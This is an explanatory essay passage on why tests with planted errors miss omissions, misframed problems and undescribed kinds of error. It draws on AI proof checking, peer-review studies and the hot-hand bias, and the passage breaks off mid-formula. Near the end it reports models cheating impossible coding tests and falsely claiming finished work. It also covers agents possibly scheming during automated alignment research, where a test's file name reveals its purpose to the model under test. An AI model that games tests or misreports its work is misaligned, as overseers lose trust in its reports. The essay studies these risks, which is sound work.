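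In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Erdős's problem 124. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked on a forum for Lean users whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was correct. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, the mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had left out a key condition, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle's proof. Every step of the proof was valid, but it settled an easier question than the one Erdős presumably had in mind.

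In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. In December 2025, they ran the AI system Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, not in Lean. Its built-in checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct, and mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them.

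| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 (79%) solved the wrong problem. If Aletheia had written every proof in Lean, the kernel would have rejected the 137 flawed answers but could have accepted all 50 that solved the wrong problem. Feng and colleagues say that formal verification cannot help with this difficulty.

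Most of the 50 arose because a technical term had more than one valid meaning and nobody had told Aletheia which one the website used. In other cases, the website or Erdős's own writings contained a copying mistake or left something out, which made the problem too easy.

A misstated problem is often easier than the intended one, so an AI system that attempts every problem will solve a disproportionate number of the misstated ones. The 79% therefore does not show that most of the 700 problems are misstated. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 problems are misstated or easy to misread, and that the system solves 90% of those but only 2% of the rest. It would solve 90 problems in the wrong version and 18 in the right one, so 83% of its correct proofs would answer the wrong question. Someone who examines only the correct proofs will see flawed framings far more often than they occur in the list.

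A tester could plant some misstatements of this kind, for example by deleting a condition from a correct Lean statement and asking a reviewer to compare the result with the original natural-language problem. The reviewer could find the error by looking for a difference between the two texts.

This kind of check would not have caught the flaw in Problem 75. Aletheia solved the problem correctly, and the proof was not easy enough to raise suspicion. The website had copied the problem accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but the wording in that paper was flawed, which Feng and colleagues learned only from outside experts. A reviewer who compared the solution with the website, and the website with the paper, would have found no discrepancy.

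## Missing considerations

A reviewer who objects to an omission has no passage to quote, whereas one who objects to a flawed framing can quote the author's question. Suppose a study reports that people who eat fish every week have fewer heart attacks. It may not mention its participants' income, sleep, medicines, taste in music or any of endless other things. Most of these omissions are harmless. The reviewer has to think of one that matters, and the tester has to show that leaving it out was a mistake.

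Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, studied a similar problem in lists of acceptable answers, which AI models write to grade other systems automatically. A reviewer can challenge a wrong entry because it is on the page, but finding a missing entry requires redoing the author's work of deciding what belongs on the list. Models that reviewed such lists caught planted wrong entries six to seven times as often as planted gaps. The ratio was smaller in a comparison that subtracted false alarms, where the catch rates were 30% for wrong entries and 9% for gaps.

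### The omissions that every system missed

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Paul Litvak's test with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, had to rely on omissions to be difficult. Its 62 categories of error, drawn partly from existing checklists, ranged from faulty statistics to measures that do not capture what they are meant to. The first errors were so basic that AI models caught almost all of them. To make subtler ones, Litvak deleted text as well as altering it. One deletion removed a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies, needs to be valid. Another removed the sentence explaining how a paper's main measure was calculated.

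Litvak gave the altered papers to general AI models and two commercial reviewing services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, between March and June 2026. An AI judge matched their comments to the planted errors.

| System | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
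| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

The systems often caught different errors, so pooling their comments helped a lot. Together, the general models caught 91 errors, and adding the commercial services raised the total to 93. The remaining seven were all omissions. The systems in the table made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, but none identified any of the seven.

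One of the seven concerned preregistration, which means publishing a plan for a study before collecting the data. The original paper had a section on this and a statement that the authors had reported all their measures, experimental manipulations and excluded participants. Litvak deleted both. Without them, a reader cannot rule out p-hacking, but no system pointed this out.

Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would have asked the authors about unreported measures. That seems right, but many sound psychology papers have no statement about unreported measures, so a paper without one does not look unusual. The deletion left the study itself no worse but made the report less complete, and reviewers may reasonably disagree about how serious that is.

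Litvak also does not say how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so it is unclear how much harder the omissions were to catch than the other errors. If 50 were deletions, and deletions were no harder to catch, the chance that all seven uncaught errors would be deletions is less than 1%. If 80 were deletions, the chance is about a fifth. Litvak also spot-checked the errors rather than checking all 100 by hand, so one or two of the seven may not be fair tests. The result suggests that omissions are harder to catch, but it does not give a catch rate for them. Litvak suggests using catch rates to estimate how common each type of error is, but that fails for errors that no system catches.

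### Checking against an original

AI models have had trouble identifying omissions even when they were given the complete original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The F1 score combines the share of missing lines that a model listed with the share of its listed lines that were actually missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%, and no model scored more than 40% on code.

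Added lines were much easier to detect than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the three models they tried scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. The researchers suspect that models miss omissions because attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates parts of a text to each other, has nothing to attend to in a gap. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores by an average of 36%. These models date from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. A simple program that compares two files would have found every missing line.

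More recent evidence comes from medicine, where AI "scribes" draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. A second model, the judge, often checks the note against the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair was complete, and the other had a single planted error, which was a missing fact in 298 pairs and something added or altered in 202. A judge was right if it scored the flawed note lower than the complete one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

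Eight versions of the judge, all answering without extended reasoning, were right on 79% to 94% of the added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% of the omissions. Letting one of them reason at length raised its accuracy on a subset of the omissions from 57% to 67%, but it also improved at spotting added and altered facts, so the gap remained.

Human reviewers may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. However, *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to spot. Neither finding is about reviewers of research papers.

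The judges improved when Fox and colleagues changed the task. In the new method, a model first lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then decides whether the note contains each one. This method was right 79% of the time on the same subset of omissions. Giving an ordinary judge a list of facts but still asking for one overall score produced only about a third of the improvement. The rest came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact.

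In practice, a judge sees only one note and must decide whether to flag it. Two versions of the method flagged 25% and 37% of the notes with a planted omission, and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of the complete ones. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the same two versions flagged 52% and 85% of those with a confirmed omission, but also 22% and 44% of those an earlier check had cleared. The error rates measured on planted omissions did not carry over to these notes because real notes leave out many small things, while each test note had one planted gap.

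This method works because the note can only leave out what is in the transcript. Even so, Fox and colleagues found it hard to say which omissions mattered. Two AI models that graded the importance of the same facts agreed at only 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With written grading rules, agreement between two models rose to 0.66. A research paper has no transcript, so a reviewer needs another source for the list of things to check.

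### Three kinds of omission

Deleting text imitates some omissions much better than others. The study of fish and heart attacks can illustrate three kinds of omission: an unreported detail, an overlooked consideration and an unknown consideration.

An unreported detail is something the authors know but leave out of the paper. Suppose 2,300 people joined a study, 300 dropped out, and the paper explains why. Reporting checklists require this information because the people who leave a study may differ from those who stay. A tester can delete the explanation, and the altered paper will look just like one whose authors forgot to include it. The tester can also use the checklist to decide whether the omission counts as an error. Litvak's deleted preregistration statement is an example.

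An overlooked consideration is one that other researchers know about but the author never thought of. In this example, it is income. Richer people may eat more fish and also have fewer heart attacks for other reasons, such as better medical care. Income would then be a common cause of both. The table shows invented figures for the 2,000 people who finished the study.

| Heart attacks | Richer participants | Poorer participants | Everyone |
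|---|---|---|---|
| Eat fish every week | 16 of 800 (2%) | 12 of 200 (6%) | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) |
| Do not | 4 of 200 (2%) | 48 of 800 (6%) | 52 of 1,000 (5.2%) |

Eating fish makes no difference to the risk within each income group, but seems to cut it almost by half when the groups are combined. An author who never asked about income would have only the last column and would report a benefit that does not exist.

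That author's paper contains nothing about income for a tester to delete. To plant the same error, the tester needs a different paper, whose authors recorded income. If the tester removed the two middle columns and every other mention of income, the result would be a paper that the first author might have written. Deletion can therefore imitate an overlooked consideration only if the tester knows of a work that dealt with it.

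Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, planted omissions by having GPT-4o damage 500 good papers on language processing. For instance, it removed comparisons with established methods. It also removed ablation studies, in which researchers switch off one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Human experts chose which changes suited each paper and checked the results. A paper damaged in this way looks as if its authors never thought of the comparison, although they had included it in the original.

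Xu and colleagues also told each AI reviewer which aspect of the paper to examine, such as the experimental design. This made the task easier than ordinary review, where nobody tells the reviewer where the gap is.

Planting an overlooked consideration has two further problems. First, it is hard to remove every trace of something the authors took seriously. Fox and colleagues tried to remove all mention of a fact from a clinical note 126 times, and 44% of the attempts failed a later check, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A research paper is longer, and a consideration such as income can affect its methods, tables and conclusions. Second, a tester can remove only considerations that some authors have included. These will tend to be the ones a field already teaches, which reviewers are more likely to know. If nearly everyone who studies fish and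 heart attacks ignores income, there may be no paper to cut it from, and few reviewers will ask about it.

An unknown consideration is one that nobody in the field has thought of. Suppose that in 2040, researchers discover a gut bacterium that gives people a taste for fish and also protects their arteries. No paper from 2026 mentions the bacterium, so a tester has nothing to delete and no reason to look for the gap. A reviewer in 2026 could still write that some unmeasured factor might explain the result, but that is true of almost every study of this type. A tester who counted the remark as finding the missing consideration would have to give the same credit to a reviewer who put it in every review.

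A good score on deleted text is therefore direct evidence only about a reviewer's ability to spot unreported details. It is weaker evidence about overlooked considerations and almost no evidence about unknown ones. A poor score doesn't rule out skill at finding overlooked considerations, since a reviewer who never asks about preregistration may still know enough about diet to ask about income.

### Checklists as a remedy

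A checklist replaces the question "What is missing?" with smaller questions that have definite answers. It also lets testers measure how well reviewers find natural omissions, because experts can use the same list to record which items a paper lacks.

*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) did this with 119 manuscripts reporting randomized trials. Each went to a junior researcher who had never reviewed a trial. After a short online course, the researcher checked the manuscript against the most important items of the CONSORT checklist, using a tool that broke each item into specific points. Pairs of experienced researchers supplied the correct answers. The beginners caught 86% of the incompletely reported items, while the journals' own reviewers had caught 20%. The beginners also wrongly flagged 39% of the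 adequately reported items, compared with 23% for the journals' reviewers.

This comparison favours the tool, because checking these items was the beginners' only task and nobody had asked the journals' reviewers to do it. But the difference is large, and the omissions occurred naturally. The beginners also compared each trial's main outcome with the one in its public registration. They caught 61% of the cases where the authors had changed it, compared with 11% for the journals' reviewers. The registration shows what the paper should contain, much as the transcript does for a clinical note.

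Merely giving reviewers a checklist seems to achieve little. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomized trials at medical journals. For half of the manuscripts, the journal emailed reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often report badly and asked them to check each one. Published trial reports covered 69.3% of the items with the email and 66.6% without it. For trial protocols, the plans for trials, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The trials measured the published articles, so some reviewers may have asked for missing items that the authors never added. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, an earlier randomized trial, also found no significant benefit from sending reviewers a checklist, although the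 reviewers did not have to fill it in and return it. In that trial, adding a methods expert to the reviewers did improve the papers.

In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) had a CONSORT specialist check eight items in each manuscript and write precise requests to the authors. The revised manuscripts adequately reported an average of 7.0 of the eight items, compared with 5.7 after ordinary review. The trial had only 24 manuscripts, and the work took about 87 minutes for each one. These results fit Fox and colleagues' finding with AI judges that a list helps most when somebody has to give a verdict on every item.

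A checklist may distract reviewers from other problems. According to Blanco and colleagues, some editors worry that reviewers who check items will comment less on a paper's importance and novelty. The fact-by-fact method for clinical notes had a similar drawback. One version was right on only 66% of the added or altered facts, worse than all eight ordinary judges.

The more basic limit is that a checklist records only omissions that people have already noticed, so it cannot include an unknown consideration. It works well for unreported details but helps only partly with overlooked considerations. A checklist can require authors to discuss common causes, but a general one cannot name the right causes for every subject. If the fish study adjusted for age and smoking, a reviewer could tick that item without thinking of income.

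A list can also look complete when it is not. *Fault trees*, a 1978 study, examined how people use diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure, such as a car not starting, into branches. It found that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". Reviewers with a long checklist may also fail to notice what is not on it. A test will not reveal this if the tester takes the planted omissions from the same checklist. Reviewers who use the checklist will then score higher, even if they are no better at finding omissions it does not cover.

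## Errors of a kind nobody had described

Nobody can give a current example of a kind of error that no one has described, but there are past examples. A famous study of basketball contained one that went uncorrected for about thirty years, although it can be explained with three coin flips.

### The hot hand

Many basketball players and fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky tested this belief in *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985). In their controlled experiment, 26 players from Cornell University took up to 100 shots each, from a distance at which they would make about half. The researchers compared each player's success rate after three or more straight hits with the rate after three or more straight misses. The averages were 49% and 45%, which was not a statistically significant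 difference. The researchers concluded that the hot hand was an illusion, and for three decades the study was a standard example of how people see patterns in chance events.

The comparison assumes that a player with no hot hand would do equally well after hits and after misses. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy*, showed that this assumption is false. Their simplest case is a fair coin flipped three times, which gives eight equally likely sequences. Someone records each flip that comes straight after a head, then calculates the share of recorded flips that are heads.

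| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Heads among them | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | none |
| TTH | 0 | – | none |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first two sequences drop out because no flip follows a head. The expected share is the average of the other six:

(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) ÷ 6 = 5/12

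The average share is about 42%, not 50%, even though the coin is fair and its flips are independent. Pooling the recorded flips instead gives four heads out of eight, or half. The bias comes from calculating a share for each sequence and then averaging the shares. HHH contains two heads that follow heads, but it counts no more in the average than THH, which contains one.

The 1985 study calculated a rate for each player, much as the table does for each sequence, and with good reason, since pooling everyone's shots would make a mixture of good and bad shooters look streaky. Miller and Sanjurjo proved that the bias affects every finite series of independent trials in which at least two trials could follow a streak. It generally shrinks as the series gets longer, but it grows with the length of the streak. If a steady 50% shooter takes 100 shots, we should expect a success rate 8 percentage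 points lower after three hits than after three misses. Nearly equal rates were therefore evidence for a hot hand rather than against it.

### What the correction changed

When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figures, the average difference between shooting accuracy after hits and after misses rose from 3 percentage points to 13 and became statistically significant. In the 2015–16 NBA season, 12 percentage points separated the best three-point shooter from the median. After the correction, 19 of the 25 players with usable data shot better after hits than after misses.

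Other researchers had replicated the 1985 result, but they had copied its method. In one replication, Olympic players took 40 shots each, and their shooting percentage was about 2 points lower after three hits than after three misses. With so few shots, the method understates the difference by about 20 points, so the corrected figure is about 18 points in favour of the hot hand. Replication guards against an unlucky sample, but not against a mistake in a method that every team uses.

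The corrected data are weaker evidence for a general hot hand than the 13 points suggest. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, reanalysed the same experiment with tests that avoid the bias, and found that most of the evidence came from one player. This player missed the first 9 shots, soon afterwards made 16 out of 17, then missed 15 out of 18 and made 16 in a row. Four of their eight tests of the whole group were significant, but only one was when they excluded this player. They also calculated that none of the four controlled shooting experiments was large enough to detect realistic changes in form after three hits or misses. The 1985 data would therefore have been poor evidence against the hot hand even without the bias.

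Miller and Sanjurjo (2024), in *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, acknowledge that the reversal had rested largely on a single statistic and on a data set too small for testing individual players. They then examined four controlled experiments, and in the working-paper version they report strong evidence of a hot hand in every data set. How common and how strong the effect is remains open to dispute, but the bias is not, because it follows from a mathematical proof and does not depend on any basketball data.

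### Thirty years of looking elsewhere

Before Miller and Sanjurjo circulated their result in 2015, a tester could have introduced this error only by accident. A tester who replaced a sound analysis with the 1985 comparison, for example, would have thought the change harmless and left it off the answer key. A tester might also have chosen the 1985 paper as a sound original in which to plant other errors, since it was famous and other teams had replicated it. If a reviewer had then objected to the comparison, the tester would probably have recorded a false alarm.

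The study had many critics. In the comments on statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *hey guess what there really is a hot hand* (2015), Miller recounts that three statisticians claimed in 1989 to have found a hot hand in one NBA player's record. Gilovich and Tversky found a coding error in the data that invalidated the claim. Ritzwoller and Romano list four later papers, published between 1999 and 2012, which showed that the 1985 experiment had little chance of detecting a hot hand of plausible size. Coding errors and small samples are both familiar faults that a tester could have planted at the time. Experts looked for and found such faults on both sides of the dispute, but the unfamiliar error remained in the main comparison.

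They probably missed it because they shared the assumption behind it. Miller and Sanjurjo report that informal conversations with researchers and surveys of students revealed a near-universal belief that the expected share of heads after a head is one half. Gelman had been interested in the subject for years and had written about the hot hand a year before his post, but he had not noticed the bias or thought to look for it. Once Miller explained it to him, he could check it in minutes with a few lines of code, which simulated a million sets of four flips and gave an average share of 41%.

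Whether the hot-hand error was wholly new depends on how broadly we define a kind of error. By 1950, statisticians had described a closely related bias in time-series analysis. Miller and Sanjurjo show that, for streaks of length one, the bias is also essentially equivalent to Berkson's bias, a form of selection bias described in 1946. A tester in 1990 could therefore have listed "selection bias" and, in a sense, covered the hot-hand error. But the tester could have planted only the selection biases they recognized, and a reviewer could have caught all of those and still accepted the 1985 comparison.

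### Choosing among the options we have thought of

One case shows that such errors can occur, but not that present-day research contains others. Philosophers of science have debated a similar inference from past theories to present ones.

Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives an everyday example of this reasoning. Two friends fall out badly, and someone later sees them jogging together. The best explanation seems to be that they have made up. But they may be former business partners who still have money matters to settle, and they may have met for that reason without having made up. An observer who has not thought of this explanation cannot weigh it against the first.

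The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that this method selects only the best of the explanations somebody has thought of, which may be "the best of a bad lot". The method is reliable only if the best explanation of all is usually among them. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, points out that even if the best explanation were generally the true one, we would still need a reason to believe that we had thought of it.

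Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, calls a conclusion reached by excluding all the alternatives an eliminative inference. A reviewer who approves a paper often reasons in a similar way, concluding that it is sound because it has none of the faults the reviewer can think of. Trusting a reviewer because of a high planted-error score involves a similar leap.

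Van Fraassen's objection doesn't establish how often the best option is missing. The philosopher Kyle Stanford looked to the history of science for an answer in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argued that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because they could think of no serious rival, and that later scientists have found one that the original evidence supported equally well. In his view, present scientists are probably no better at thinking of every serious alternative, so we should not trust theories that rest on eliminating the known ones.

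We can adapt the argument to errors:

1. Past reviewers often approved work containing kinds of error that nobody had described, even though they had the means to detect them.
2. Present reviewers and testers are probably no better at thinking of every kind.
3. Therefore, work that passes every known check may still contain errors of unknown kinds.

The hot-hand case fits the first step well. Stanford's argument concerns alternatives that the evidence of the time already supported, and anyone in 1985 could have written out the eight sequences.

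Mizrahi, in *An Absurd Consequence of Stanford’s New Induction over the History of Science*, discusses a more closely related argument, that because past philosophers typically failed to think of serious objections to their theories, present philosophers probably fail too. He doesn't endorse this conclusion, but uses it to show that Stanford's reasoning undermines itself, because the view that we should not believe our best scientific theories is a philosophical theory, and by the same reasoning we should not believe it either.

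### Which replies work for errors

The charge that the argument about errors defeats itself weakens it only slightly. The argument may well contain an error nobody has described, which is a reason to hold its conclusion less firmly. But doubting the argument doesn't turn a planted-error score into evidence about the kinds of error the test left out. The charge works best against someone who says we should not believe our theories at all, whereas the conclusion here is only that a clean review leaves some risk.

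Mizrahi's other, more serious complaint is that historical arguments of this type rest on cherry-picked examples instead of random samples. The hot hand is one such example, and people remember it because the mistake was so surprising. A fair estimate would start with a random sample of papers from, say, 1985 and count how many contain an error of a kind described only later. Even that count would be too low, since it would omit any errors still undiscovered today. We cannot tell from the history of one famous paper whether unanticipated errors make up 1% or 20% of the serious errors in a field.

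*Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) discusses the objection that individual scientists may miss an alternative that the scientific community as a whole does think of. This offers little reassurance about a planted test, because a single team usually makes it and can plant only errors that team knows about. Recruiting testers from several fields could improve the test. An econometrician who knew the related bias in time series might have been more likely than a psychologist to suspect the hot-hand comparison. Even so, the wider community had all the necessary ideas by 1950, and no one combined them in a published criticism of the 1985 study until about thirty years after it appeared.

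Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, distinguishes philosophers who reject van Fraassen's objection from those who accept that the method needs reformulating. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, reformulates the method so that people may infer the best explanation only once they have justified beliefs about all the easily available ones, which usually happens late in an inquiry. A tester could follow a similar rule and trust a list of errors only in a field that has studied its own mistakes for a long time. This seems sensible, but the hot hand shows how hard it can be to tell when a field has reached that point. By 2003, the 1985 study had been famous for almost two decades, and people could reasonably have believed that they knew all its easily available faults, but it had a bias that was easy to verify and evidently hard to think of.

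Defenders of science also reply that much of an old theory often survives when a new one replaces it. Some of the 1985 paper may likewise have survived its correction. According to a later post on Gelman's blog, *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015), two of the paper's three findings remain valid at some level, that fans greatly overestimate the effect and that people see streaks even in random sequences. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, also argues that the correction contradicts the claim that there is no hot hand, but not the claim that people perceive too much of one. But Miller and Sanjurjo say that existing evidence doesn't clearly show that players and coaches overestimate the hot hand. An unanticipated error need not ruin everything in a paper, so a reviewer who misses one may still have given useful advice about the rest.

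Errors also differ from theories in that people can sometimes detect an error without having thought of its kind, whereas nobody can test a theory before someone thinks of it. If a reviewer in 1985 had run the study's comparison on simulated coin flips, the result would have been off by about 8 points, and the reviewer would have known something was wrong without having a name for it. Software tests catch unfamiliar faults in the same way. Stanford's pessimism therefore applies best to faults that no such check can reveal, such as a badly chosen question.

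### Does the list catch up?

An optimist can reply that every discovery adds to the errors that testers can plant, and the hot hand supports this up to a point. A tester can now take a study that analyses streaks correctly, replace its method with the 1985 comparison, and know that the result is wrong. Explanations of the bias are easy to find. For example, the econometrics website De Econometrist (2026) works through the case of four coin flips, where the expected share of heads among flips that follow a head is 40.5%.

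However, the list grows only when errors come to light, and this one took thirty years to find even though conditions were unusually favorable. The study was famous, its conclusion annoyed many basketball players, and its raw data had survived. A similar mistake in an obscure paper with no public data might never be noticed. Even in this case, Miller and Sanjurjo could not get the raw data for one of the replications and had to work from the published averages.

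Someone must also describe what kind of error it is. Miller and Sanjurjo named the bias, proved when it occurs and showed how to calculate its size. If they had shown only that another analysis of the same shots gave a different answer, testers would have known that one paper was doubtful but not how to plant the same mistake in other papers.

The description has to include when the error matters, and people can get this wrong even after they have learned about the bias. Another post on Gelman's blog, *gilovich doubles hot hand denial* (2017), quotes Gilovich's reply that the samples were large enough for the original conclusions to stand. Each player took about 100 shots, but few came after three hits in a row, and for some players only three did. De Econometrist makes the opposite mistake by applying the 40.5% from four coin flips to the basketball players. For a steady 50% shooter who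 takes 100 shots, the expected hit rate after a single hit is about 49.5%. A tester who made either mistake could dismiss a serious flaw or plant a harmless one.

The list of described errors can grow while the number of undescribed ones stays the same. Suppose a field has 20 kinds of error that nobody has described. Each year, researchers describe a tenth of them, and new methods introduce two more. After ten years, testers can plant 20 more kinds of error, but there are still 20 that they can't. In general, if new methods introduce *c* kinds a year and researchers describe a fraction *d* of the unknown ones each year, the number of unknown kinds settles at *c*/*d*, so it falls towards zero only if the field stops changing its methods.

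The uncovered share, *u*, can rise because papers improve. Suppose a hundred papers contain 80 errors of covered kinds and 20 of other kinds, so *u* is 20%. If authors learn from the published list and halve the number of covered errors, 40 covered and 20 uncovered errors remain, and *u* rises to 33%. A planted test then represents a smaller share of the papers' errors.

### Can a planted test measure the skill of finding new errors?

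Someone had to find each kind of error on a checklist before it could be listed. Some people can evidently find errors of a kind nobody has described, as Miller and Sanjurjo did in a paper that experts had been reading for decades. If tests with planted errors measured this skill, a high score would also be evidence of how often a reviewer catches unknown kinds of error, and it would matter much less that testers cannot plant them.

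A planted test probably measures part of the skill of finding new kinds of error. To find one, a reviewer has to redo calculations and check even the steps that look natural. These habits also help with familiar errors, so a low score suggests that a reviewer will be weak at finding both kinds.

A high score is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have earned it by recognizing textbook faults. In 2010, noticing the bias in the hot hand analysis would have taken originality, but a reviewer in 2026 only has to remember reading about it. An AI reviewer was probably trained on many explanations of it. Testers can plant the error because people have described it, but those descriptions also let a reviewer catch it from memory.

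The history of the study also suggests that skill at finding familiar errors is not enough to find a new kind. The critics who calculated that the experiment was too small were good at finding a standard statistical fault and would presumably have caught a planted one, but they did not report the bias. This is weak evidence, because nobody gave these critics a test with planted errors, and nobody knows how Miller and Sanjurjo would have scored on one.

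Such discoveries are so rare that even a strong link between the two skills would barely help in choosing a reviewer. Suppose that 1,000 reviewers take a planted test and 200 get high scores, and that only two of the 1,000 would have noticed the hot-hand bias in 2010, both among the 200 high scorers. The other 99% of the high scorers would still have missed it.

A tester could come closer to testing the general skill by planting an error that is new to the reviewer, though not to the tester. Tests built from errors discovered later do this with real mistakes. A tester could also put an invented statistic with a hidden bias in an otherwise sound paper. No reviewer could recognize the bias from a textbook, but one who tried the statistic on random data would find it. The tester would have to avoid drawing attention to the statistic. In the hot-hand study, the comparison looked so natural that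 hardly anyone thought to check it.

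## Work beyond the testers' ability

To plant an error, a tester has to understand the work well enough to know that the change makes it wrong. For most published papers, some expert can do this. But AI systems now write research that few people can check in full, and they may eventually write research that nobody can. The tester can then plant only errors that people understand, while the work may contain errors of other kinds.

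### Why errors in AI-written research may be harder to find

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. A leading plan is to hand more of this research to AI agents, with each generation helping to establish that the next is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this could lead people to deploy a dangerous system while sincerely believing it is safe. Each round of research would end in a safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next agent is to be scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and base their argument only on ordinary mistakes.

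It starts from tasks that have no clear test of success and that people judge badly. For example, researchers cannot safely test a suspect AI system by putting it where it could do serious harm. They have to measure something else, such as how honestly the system answers test questions, and then judge how much the result reveals about its behaviour in use. A mistake in that judgement is a flawed framing. An agent trained on people's ratings of such judgements will also learn the raters' mistakes.

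Human researchers make the same kinds of mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that reviewers will miss more of them in AI-written work. Training on human approval reduces the mistakes people notice, but not the ones they overlook. Agents can make mistakes no human would make. They can also write more papers than people have time to read carefully. Agents that share training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are likely to make mistakes in the same places. Finally, a safety argument for a very advanced system may use concepts people cannot understand.

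The point about unfamiliar mistakes seems the weakest of the five. In one example, an agent names its test for scheming `scheming_test.py`, which gives away the test's purpose to the model under test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to check file names. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argues more broadly that people developed their checks, such as counting the instruments after an operation, around common human mistakes. But a strange mistake can also be obvious. The paper's examples include chatbots that recommended putting glue on pizza.

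The case rests mostly on argument rather than measurement, though Bowkis and colleagues cite some failures of recent models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. The researchers acknowledge that many such errors are relatively easy to catch at present. These figures show that models produce misleading work, but not that competent reviewers miss it.

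The argument also covers only part of alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known problems, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The study scored methods on public benchmarks, so a mistaken human judgement could not make a bad method look good, although someone still had to decide that the benchmarks measure deception well.

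In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the ether, until experiments and then relativity theory led them to drop the idea. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on this process, because a mistaken safety assessment may not come to light until a dangerous system is deployed.

### What is left after review

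Even a good reviewer changes the mix of errors in the work that passes. Suppose an agent's drafts contain 1,000 errors, and 900 are of kinds that the tests cover. If the reviewer catches 95% of those and 20% of the rest, 45 covered errors and 80 others remain.

| | Errors in the drafts | Caught | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered kinds | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| Other kinds | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 875 | 125 |

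Uncovered kinds made up 10% of the errors before review and 64% afterwards. In the notation of the coverage formula, their share of the remaining errors is

*u*(1 − *b*) ÷ [*u*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *u*)(1 − *a*)]

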